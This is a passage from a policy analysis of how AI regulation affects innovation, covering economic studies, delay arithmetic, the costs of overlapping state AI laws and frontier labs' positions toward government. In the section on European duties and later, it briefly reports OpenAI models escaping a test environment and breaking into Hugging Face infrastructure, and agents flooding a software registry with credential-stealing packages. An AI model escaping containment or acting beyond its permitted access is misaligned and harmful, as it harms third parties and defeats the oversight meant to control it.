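The best evidence that companies innovate less when rules become heavier comes from France. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses a threshold in French labor law, which becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. If these duties discourage innovation, firms just below the threshold should be the most reluctant to innovate, because a successful new product would make them grow past it.

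The study covers 182,347 firms that started with 10 to 100 employees, between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with patents dropped just below 50 employees. Firms near the threshold might differ from others for some unrelated reason, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose. Manufacturers usually patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if they were avoiding growth.

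Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from existing firms innovating less rather than from fewer firms starting. The rules reduced only patents for small improvements. A firm that was going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for an innovation big enough to justify the extra burden.

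SB 53 also has thresholds, so the French estimate is a reasonable guide to how companies approaching them might behave. A company with revenue of $480 million might put off a new product or train its next model with slightly less computing power. But few companies are near the thresholds, and the estimate is a poor guide to the leading labs. OpenAI and Google are far above the thresholds and cannot avoid the duties by growing a little more slowly. The French sample also excluded the largest firms, and a frontier model is closer to the big innovations that the rules did not reduce than to the small ones that they did.

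In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. They estimate that the lower rate of entry would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by 32% in the long run.

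The study found that the number of apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations soon after launch fell almost as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps were not just ones that few people would have used. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that stops half of the attempts also stops nearly half of the successes. This is probably the strongest general argument against regulation that raises the cost of trying something new.

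But the study had no comparison group of apps that the law did not affect, and Google's own removal of outdated apps could explain much of the data. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had announced this cleanup, its first on that scale in ten years, in December 2017. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect and had been losing them at a similar rate before. Downloads rose by about 16% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

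Janßen and colleagues concluded that the timing of Google's policy changes did not match the spike in exits, but the University of Oxford response argues that they overlooked the cleanup. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers avoids this problem because it measured developers' own decisions. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Since only developers still in business answered, the true shares may be higher. The law almost certainly reduced the number of apps, though probably by much less than a third.

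An app developer who earns a few thousand dollars a year from advertising has much more in common with companies that build products on existing models than with a frontier lab. There are thousands of these companies, most are small, and few can predict which product will sell. Frontier laws mostly exempt them. If a legislature extended similar duties to every business using AI, it could expect some of the losses that the German developers described.

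Rogers studied the opposite change, in which a regulator removes requirements. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and sometimes moves a type of device to a less demanding class. When it moved devices such as soft contact lenses from the strictest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled compared with similar devices. Ten times as many new firms entered. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries or deaths.

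These effects are very large, and the study has better comparison groups than the GDPR study. But the FDA relaxes its rules only for established devices, after years of safety data. Rogers says the results concern improvements to existing types of device, not radical innovation. They don't show that a regulator could safely skip testing a device nobody has used before, and a new frontier model is more like that device.

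These studies are more relevant to models that were once at the frontier and are now ordinary. The FDA considered the change for contact lenses for about ten years before announcing it in 1994, and manufacturers faced the stricter rules throughout. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness. As computing becomes cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed 10^26 operations, and unless officials raise the threshold, the law will gradually cover the kind of incremental work that the studies found most sensitive to regulation.

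Delay can also discourage investment by shortening the time in which a product earns money. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of EU device law, notes that until recently the claim that delay reduces device innovation in the EU rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a 2026 economic model with a clearer mechanism. A patent runs from filing, so every month of assessment removes a month of patent-protected sales. According to the model, extending protection for the riskiest devices by three years would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The mechanism is similar for frontier AI labs, although they depend less on patents than on being ahead of their competitors. If a company with a six-month lead has to wait two months before selling its model, it loses a third of that lead unless its competitors have to wait too.

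### Whether anything makes up for the loss

The best-known argument that regulation can help innovation is the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to find improvements they had overlooked, and that these can offset part or all of the cost of complying. The weak form of the hypothesis is only that regulation leads to more innovation of some kind, while the strong form is that the regulated firms end up better off.

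*Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry*, a commentary, cites American environmental rules and British drug regulation as cases where regulation encouraged innovation, but warns that direct causes are difficult to detect. Research on labor law is also divided. Aghion and colleagues cite a study in which American states that strengthened job protection had more innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot easily dismiss them and keep the benefits. Another study of the same changes in state law found that productivity and employment fell.

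The French data give some support to the weak form. Firms under the heavier labor rules innovated less in total, but they shifted their inventions toward machines and methods that save labor. AI rules could have a similar effect on what companies invent. A law that blocks a model until its safeguards improve makes better safeguards very valuable, because the company that develops them first can release first. A law with a compute threshold rewards methods that get more ability from less computing power, which is a technical advance but may defeat the purpose of the law. Neither example supports the strong form, because a company can become very good at safeguards and still develop new capabilities more slowly than it would without the law.

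Some scholars argue that regulation may also encourage companies to enter a market, because a regulator's approval gives customers confidence in new products. Rogers's results count against this for established devices, since entry rose when the FDA relaxed its requirements. If confidence in the FDA had attracted companies, entry should have fallen. The argument is more plausible for unfamiliar products. A hospital or bank can judge a contact lens or a spreadsheet from long experience, but it has no good way to find out for itself whether a new AI model will leak data or help an attacker.

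Rogers also found that exposure to lawsuits improved safety. FDA approval protected manufacturers from many injury claims. When the FDA moved low-risk devices to its lightest class, manufacturers lost that protection, and reports of harm fell. The improvement was strongest among large firms, which could not escape a judgment by going bankrupt. This suggests that an AI law requiring both tests and full liability would improve safety more than one granting immunity to companies that pass the tests. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because the damages could exceed what even a large company can pay.

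The accidents that regulation prevents could matter more than any of these effects. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, almost nobody in the United States started building a nuclear plant for a long time. Costs were already rising, so the accident was not the only cause, but it shows how one company's failure can damage a whole industry. A rule that makes such an accident less likely may save more development time than it takes.

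If a rule delays development by D days and reduces the probability of an L-day shutdown by p, it saves time on average when p × L is greater than D. A rule that delays development by 10 days would have to reduce the chance of a 100-day shutdown by more than 10 percentage points. For a 1,000-day shutdown, a reduction of just over one point would be enough. Nobody knows these probabilities for frontier AI, and people who disagree about regulation are often disagreeing about them. The calculation also leaves out deaths and damage, which are the main reason for having the rules.

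### Evidence from the AI laws themselves

The effect of the AI laws is still difficult to measure directly. Only SB 53 is in force, and it took effect just eleven months ago. The few companies with heavier duties under SB 53 all became subject to them on the same day, so there is no similar group of American frontier labs outside the law for comparison. Spending on AI was also rising so fast for other reasons that even a 5% reduction would be hard to detect.

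Data on new companies have the same problem, and they are also a poor test of the state laws because almost no company starts out with the $500 million in revenue that triggers the laws' main duties. A fall in the number of AI start-ups in 2026 would therefore more likely come from interest rates or competition than from SB 53. The laws could still discourage investors who hope to fund the next frontier lab, but that would affect a handful of companies over many years.

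Late releases in Europe are easier to observe but just as hard to interpret. The AI Act may be why a company launches a product in the EU months after its American launch, but privacy law, competition law or a shortage of computing capacity could also explain the delay. Whatever the cause, Europeans lose something, as do European companies that would have built on the product. But the model already exists, so the delay is evidence about access to innovation and provides little evidence about how fast the frontier advances.

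The fall in the Nasdaq Composite index after the 2026 midterm elections is weak evidence of what investors expect AI safety rules to cost. Share prices seem to offer a quicker measure of such costs, because investors try to anticipate them before companies pay them. The index fell 5.5% on November 5, 2026, two days after the elections. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the largest companies in the index lost $2.5 trillion in market value. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) presents the fall as the market's response to a Congress that will define how fast AI develops and how governments regulate it.

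The timing is one problem. Investors already knew on November 4 that Democrats had won Congress, and the Dow Jones index rose 3% that day, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Asian markets then dropped sharply before American markets opened the next morning. Some chip companies had reported weak earnings, and the Nasdaq had been sliding since October 6. Higher interest rates had also made it more expensive for companies to borrow to build data centers.

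The pattern of losses suggests that they had more to do with limits on data centers than with model regulation. Voters had just passed most of 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction, and Democrats who had promised to resist the projects won governorships, including in Texas. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. The chipmaker AMD fell 17%, Nvidia 9% and the data center company CoreWeave 10%. Alphabet, which owns a frontier lab through Google, fell only 2.2%, less than half as much as the index.

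Investors may also have feared AI laws, since a limit on computing power for research would hurt chipmakers too. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) quotes an investment officer who mentioned both AI regulation and opposition to data centers. Nobody can tell from one day of prices how much of the fall each caused. Restrictions on data centers could also slow AI development considerably by limiting the supply of computing power, but the voters were mainly concerned about water and electricity, which a lighter safety law would not address.

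Share prices also measure expected profits, which can move differently from innovation. A rule that kept out new competitors could raise the value of existing companies while reducing innovation. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, when the company announced its waiting period and delayed its next pretraining run. This rise doesn't show that investors want AI companies to slow down, and the opposite reaction on November 5, when shares fell, is not a reliable measure of the cost of regulation.

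### How much a delay slows the pace

Without good data on AI laws, arithmetic gives a better idea of what a delay does. Suppose a company takes T days to develop each generation of models, and a rule adds D days that cannot overlap with any other work. Each generation then takes T + D days, and the company's pace falls to this fraction of what it was:

pace = T / (T + D)

With 180 days per generation and a 60-day delay, the pace is 180/240, or 75%. Progress that would have taken three years takes four.

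Usually some of the delay does overlap with other work. While an outside tester examines a finished model, the company's researchers can prepare data for the next one, try out new training methods or even start the next training run. If s is the share of the delay that overlaps, only the rest slows the company down:

pace = T / (T + (1 − s) × D)

The table gives the pace under a 60-day delay for three lengths of generation.

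| Days per generation | No overlap | Half overlaps | 90% overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 75% | 86% | 97% |
| 90 | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| 30 | 33% | 50% | 83% |

If all of the delay overlaps with work on the next model, the pace of development does not change. Every model reaches customers 60 days late, which is a real loss to them, but after ten generations they are still only 60 days behind. A rule that requires testing before release but lets the company use the model internally would have close to this effect. A rule that stops the company from training or from using its newest model can put it further behind with each generation.

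The table also shows that a fixed delay matters more as development speeds up. If development doesn't overlap with the delay, sixty days reduces the pace by a quarter when a generation takes six months, and by two-thirds when it takes one month. The same law may therefore slow a company more as it uses AI to do more of its research. Amodei considers this an advantage, and compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. Someone who wants faster progress would see it as a reason to give the rule an expiry date.

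Researchers can keep using a company's previous model during a waiting period, so how much work they can do on the next model depends on how much they need the newest one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, or about four months, and that a 14-day wait would cause a delay of 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new model.

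The delays that Gould and Bostock calculate are still much shorter than the waits added together. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's plan, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would come once AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. Six waits of 60 days with no overlap would total 360 days, almost three times the delay that Gould and Bostock calculate for waits of that length. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice their figure for 14-day waits. Their model does not necessarily involve six generations, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that more than half of the waiting time would overlap with useful research.

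Lifland and the AI Futures Project estimate smaller delays from the 14-day wait. If it applied throughout the period of rapid improvement, they estimate it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Such forecasts depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody has been able to check for systems that don't yet exist, so they are better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

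### A delay at one company and a delay for all

A delay in one company's schedule can be much longer than the delay it causes in overall progress. Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, and Lifland's group's median estimate is that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, roughly 5 to 7% of the 42 days. In the formula's terms, more than 90% of the delay overlaps with other work. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving the training methods in the meantime, which may make the run that starts in January better.

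Competitors reduce the effect further when only one company waits. The frontier is set by the most capable model, whoever built it. Suppose the leading company is 14 days ahead of its nearest competitor and delays a model by 42 days. The competitor takes the lead after 14 days, so the frontier is delayed by at most 14 days, and the company that waited ends up 28 days behind. If the company was not leading, its delay doesn't affect the frontier. When a rule makes every company wait 42 days, the frontier is delayed by the full 42 days, minus any overlap, and the order of the companies stays the same.

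The harm a delay does to a company can therefore differ greatly from its effect on progress. A rule that delays only one company harms that company most, because it may lose customers and staff to competitors, but slows the technology least. When a rule delays every company, each loses much less because its customers have nowhere better to go, but users everywhere get the next generation later. This makes a company's complaints about a rule a poor measure of the rule's effect on innovation.

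A voluntary delay could have a wider effect if other companies copied it. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because companies compete for employees and customers who care about them, and he writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Competitors seem most likely to copy inexpensive measures, such as publishing a risk report, and less likely to copy a long delay, because they gain the most by not copying it.

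A rule for all American companies would also leave out foreign ones, and opponents of slowing down often point to China. If Chinese companies were six months behind and developed their models independently, an American delay could set the world's frontier back by at most six months before they took the lead. But Chinese companies rely partly on American work. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow them too, since they can train their models on the outputs of American ones or steal American methods and models. They would gain less from copying if American models were less capable. How much they would slow down depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, and the effect will shrink as their own research improves.

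## What fragmented rules cost

Frontier AI labs are subject to the laws of several governments at once, and companies often object more to having to follow many laws than to any one of them.

Fragmentation means that several jurisdictions regulate the same activity with different rules. It is separate from strictness. If fifty states passed the same light disclosure law word for word, a company would deal with fifty agencies but have only one set of rules to learn, so the rules would not be fragmented. A single national license that took a year to obtain would be very strict but uniform. A company that complains about a patchwork may therefore gain nothing from a national law that is much stricter than the state laws it replaces.

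What fragmentation costs depends on how the rules fit together:

- **Duplicate duties** ask for the same thing more than once, such as the same incident report to two agencies.
- **Differing duties** ask for different things that a company can do together, such as a report within 15 days in one state and within 72 hours in another.
- **Conflicting duties** cannot all be met. One state might require a company to publish the full results of a weapons test while another forbids it.

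A company with enough staff can meet duplicate and differing duties, though doing so takes money and attention. But if duties conflict, it has to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets.

### Three state laws with mostly the same text

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mostly duplicate one another. They share a threshold of 10^26 operations, a $500 million revenue test for large developers and a definition of catastrophic risk. Each requires a safety framework covering the same ten topics in the same order, from the use of national and international standards to the risks of using the company's own models internally. Each also requires a report with every new model that gives the same seven basic facts and, for large developers, the same four summaries of safety work. A company can put all of this in its system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois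 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template, and Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical".

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
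| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Notice of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
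| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The incident deadlines are easy to reconcile, even though they look like the sharpest difference, because a company that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company has 72 hours, which can start as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses the same test. All three states require the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, so a company can send the same report to all three.

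Smaller changes in wording could matter more. California's framework has to describe how a company "approaches" the ten topics, while New York's has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The bare-bones framework that xAI publishes to comply with California's law might not be enough in New York. New York's oversight office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

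The audit is the largest addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. An audit examines the whole company's practices, so it would probably cover much of what California and New York want to know, but neither state counts it toward its own requirements.

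California, New York and Illinois each require their own filing, even from a company that has already filed with another state. All three can accept equivalent federal rules, but California and New York would do so only for incident reporting, and New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would let a federal rule substitute for more of its act, but only if the rule also required independent audits.

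The three laws' main duties do not obviously conflict. Each law also lets a company redact a published document where federal or state law requires it, which would settle some conflicts over publication if they arose.

### European duties and possible divergence

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. According to CSIS, a provider of a general-purpose model trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European AI Office can apply these heavier duties to smaller models it considers dangerous enough.

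In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, because the EU's threshold is lower, its heavier duties could apply to about eighteen models and the American state laws to three. The true numbers are probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

The act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Companies that sign it must consider harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity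 breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The duties have applied since August 2025. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's main proposal to change that timetable, from November 2025, concerned separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, so a European fine could be hundreds of times larger than an American state's.

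An incident in July 2026 showed how differently the laws can treat the same event. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains why it is uncertain whether the act required this. The act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the break-in caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI had not reported an earlier incident, in May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

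California's law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, so it may not have required a report of the break-in. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers such cases. LawAI wants California to go further and require reports of near misses and of incidents involving models below the compute threshold. If California adopted these changes and the other two states did not, the three laws would no longer share a definition of the most important event they cover.

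The laws could come to differ in other ways. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said that the state could also require safeguards like a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). CSIS had found that this idea lost support after California's failed 2024 bill, and that none of the newer bills it compared in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included it. The Michigan bill, which is not close to passing, would define its scope by spending on computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for a model and $100 million for the developer's models over a year. It could therefore cover cheap but capable models that the other states exempt.

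### A simple model of the cost

Some compliance work serves every jurisdiction and some serves only one. If F is the annual cost of the shared work, such as testing models and writing a safety framework, and e is what each jurisdiction adds, the total for n jurisdictions is:

cost = F + n × e

Suppose F is $15 million, the earlier figure for a compliance staff of 30, which is probably high. If the laws are nearly identical, each state might add $1 million, half for one employee and half for fees and outside lawyers. If they diverge, each state might add $6 million, because the company would also need ten more employees to run separate tests and prepare separate documents. These figures are illustrative assumptions. The table compares the totals with the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold.

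| States with a law | Near-identical laws | Share of revenue | Divergent laws | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $18 million | 3.6% | $33 million | 6.6% |
| 10 | $25 million | 5% | $75 million | 15% |
| 50 | $65 million | 13% | $315 million | 63% |

Complying with a single law would cost the company $16 million, and replacing it with three near-identical laws would add only $2 million. If the three laws diverged, fragmentation would add $12 million to the $21 million that one law would cost. Today's state laws are much closer to the near-identical case, even allowing for the Illinois audit.

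The size of the company matters at least as much. Complying with fifty divergent laws would cost a company at the threshold 63% of its revenue, but a company with revenue of $50 billion only 0.63%. On these assumptions, patchwork costs could not reach 1% of the larger company's revenue, because that would take more than eighty jurisdictions with divergent laws. The objection to fragmentation is therefore much stronger for companies just large enough for the laws to cover than for OpenAI or Google.

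The model leaves out delay. If three states each required a 30-day test before release, a company would lose 30 days if it could run the tests at the same time and 90 if it had to run them one after another. Such a delay could easily cost a leading lab more than all the staff in the table. None of the three state laws requires a government test or approval before release, so this cost is still hypothetical.

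Fees are a small part of the cost that each state's rules add. New York and Illinois both charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of administering their laws. If an office cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million. The same few companies would pay for both states' offices, even where both reviewed the same documents.

### How many state laws there are

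People who warn about a patchwork of state and local AI laws cite the number of bills more often than an estimate of what the laws would cost frontier developers. An article in Lawfare, for example, refers to about 1,000 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and urges Congress to prevent "a patchwork of conflicting and costly" state and local policies. That number is accurate, but a frontier lab has to follow far fewer laws.

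MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025, up from 634 in 2024. Of the 2025 bills, 144, or about 12%, became law. Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports more than 1,500 under consideration in 2026.

Many of these bills have little to do with companies that develop AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210, of which about 20 had passed.

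Steven Adler's 2025 *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* found that about 40% of the bills did not really seem to be about AI. About 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on AI developers, which leaves roughly 60 in every 1,000. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 bills proposed each year mattered for frontier development. About 80% of state bills never become law, so at that rate 40 bills would produce about eight laws. Adler also asks critics to point to actual contradictions between the laws instead of implying them through the number of bills.

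Few state AI laws regulate frontier AI broadly. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports 159 AI laws enacted in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. Only California's and New York's were broad frontier laws, and Illinois enacted one a few days after July 1. Connecticut also passed protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but without the other duties in the broad laws. Writing about possible federal preemption in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, Dean Ball concedes that the vast majority of the 1,000 state AI bills do not matter.

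The patchwork is more serious for companies that sell AI products to the public. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, at least a dozen of which became law. Babwah Brennen finds real differences among these laws, including on age verification and parental supervision. Other new laws cover automated pricing and health insurers' use of AI. A start-up with a companion chatbot may face a dozen different laws even though it is far too small for the main duties of any frontier law to apply to it. OpenAI faces both kinds of law because it develops frontier models and sells a chatbot.

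An industry estimate of the patchwork's cost could therefore be too high or too low. If it includes the shared work, it overstates what a single national law would save. Multiplying the cost of one law by the number of states is valid only if companies start from scratch in each state. Counting bills instead of laws makes the estimate too high by a factor of about eight, even before excluding laws that do not apply to the company in question. The estimate could be too low if it leaves out launches that companies delay or abandon because they cannot tell what a state requires.

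### Following the strictest rule everywhere

When rules differ, a company can often save money by meeting the strictest one everywhere. A frontier model usually has the same weights in every state, and a safety framework posted online is public in all of them. A team that can report an incident in 72 hours has little reason to maintain a slower process for California. If the company with ten divergent laws could satisfy them all through one program with 20 extra employees, it would spend $35 million instead of $75 million: $15 million on the shared work, $10 million on the extra staff and $10 million on filings and fees.

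OpenAI had opposed earlier efforts to pass such laws but endorsed the Illinois bill. Engine reports that the company saw this as federalism in reverse, with rules from a few big states becoming the national standard in practice. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide, the "Brussels effect". CSIS doubts that this explains why AI laws resemble one another. It argues that they developed together, with many of the same companies, researchers and civil society groups advising legislators on both sides of the Atlantic.

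Following the strictest law is harder when no single law is strictest on every point. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident that involves a death, while the EU's code allows ten days. But the code allows only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company can meet the shortest deadline for each type of incident, but it is then following a combined rule stricter than any legislature passed.

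Cost can also keep a company from following a common standard. A company would probably not delay a model worldwide by 60 days because a state with 1% of its customers required the wait. It would release the model late in that state or not at all, and people there would lose access. California has more influence because it is a very large market and many of the labs are based there. When two laws conflict, a common standard is impossible because obeying one law means breaking the other.

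States can also enforce identical wording differently. New York's office could reject a framework that California's attorney general considers adequate. Until officials say how they read the law, a company can only guess which reading is strictest.

### The case for letting states differ

The best argument for letting states try different safety rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for AI policy. California's 2024 bill would have placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers. The lighter SB 53 replaced it, and Governor Newsom called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators added an outside-evaluator requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Illinois has now adopted a similar requirement, so from 2028 other governments can see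 whether the audits find anything useful and what they cost.

But the same few companies fall under all three laws, which weakens the experiment. If they keep compliance costs down by following the strictest rule everywhere, they will behave the same way in every state. Illinois may learn whether its auditors find problems, but nobody will be able to compare audited labs with similar unaudited ones.

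States can also act faster than Congress. California ordered a review of its definition of an incident in the same year as the Hugging Face break-in. A law passed quickly may contain mistakes, but one state's mistake is easier to correct than a national one, at least if companies have not already applied the rule everywhere.

Local accountability is a weaker argument for state regulation of frontier models than for state regulation of most other subjects. If companies apply California's rules nationwide, those rules also affect people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Still, voters can remove their own state's officials for ignoring a danger or driving companies away. The public can also report incidents to officials in all three states, and EconoTimes reports that New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

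State agencies also need staff to use the information they collect. Spangler reports that Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new oversight office in September 2026, little more than three months before the law takes effect. Three small offices examining the same companies' reports may notice less than one larger office would. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. They could then divide some of the work without first agreeing on a single law.

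## Cooperative and adversarial approaches to government

Cooperative engagement means accepting rules or working with officials on them, by offering information, drafting help or voluntary commitments. Adversarial engagement means contesting rules or officials through opposition lobbying, election spending, lawsuits or refusal. Frontier labs often do both at once. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic published its proposal for a federal law, and Amodei wrote that he was grateful for President Trump's executive order on testing. That month the company was also asking a federal court to overturn a Pentagon decision that had shut it out of military work.

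Such a company does not fit sensibly on a single scale from cooperative to adversarial, because the scale combines two separate matters: whether a company favors or opposes binding rules, and whether it is on good or bad terms with the officials in power. If those officials dislike regulation, a company can get on well with them by opposing new laws, and a company that wants strict laws may come into conflict with them. The table shows where five labs and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, stand on both matters.

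| Company | Binding federal rules | State AI laws | EU code of practice | Terms with the Trump administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants mandatory testing and a power to block models | Supported all three frontier laws | Signed | In court against the Pentagon since March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory testing without a power to block | Opposed earlier bills, endorsed the Illinois one | Signed | Good |
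| Google | Prefers one national framework | Wants federal law to override them | Signed, with reservations | Good |
| Meta | Prefers one national policy | Funds election groups to influence them | Refused | Good |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, has called for a regulator | Publishes a minimal framework, sued over another California law | Signed one chapter of three | Good again after a public break in 2025 |
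| a16z | Wants one federal law | Wants federal law to override them | Does not apply to investors | Good |

All five labs also signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Signing shows that they want decent relations with the White House, but not whether they would accept a law.

### Positions on binding rules

Anthropic expanded its regulatory demands twice during 2026. It began the year asking mainly for disclosure because, according to Amodei, few policymakers would have accepted more while AI looked like an ordinary consumer technology. In June, after the Mythos model appeared, he asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

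By September, Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for a law to require them, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

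Quartz reports that Anthropic wants state AI laws to stay in force unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. Most of the industry is more willing to give up the state laws before knowing what would replace them.

OpenAI has moved further from its original position. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws if the companies cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Since then it has endorsed the Illinois law and proposed compulsory federal testing. OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that Congress should require tests, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model that does badly on one.

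Google also asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and Meta has complained about a growing number of inconsistent state rules. Neither company has asked for anything like the blocking power that Anthropic wants. Their position could fit a fairly strict national law or almost none, so a legislator would learn more by asking which duties they would accept than whether they support a national standard.

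Musk's xAI, now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, is the hardest company to classify as cooperative or adversarial. Musk endorsed California's ambitious safety bill in 2024, when most of the industry opposed it. But the company publishes only a minimal safety framework under the weaker law that followed, and in December 2025 it sued California over a different law, which requires developers to describe their training data. A founder's general support for regulation is evidently a poor predictor of how his company will treat a particular rule.

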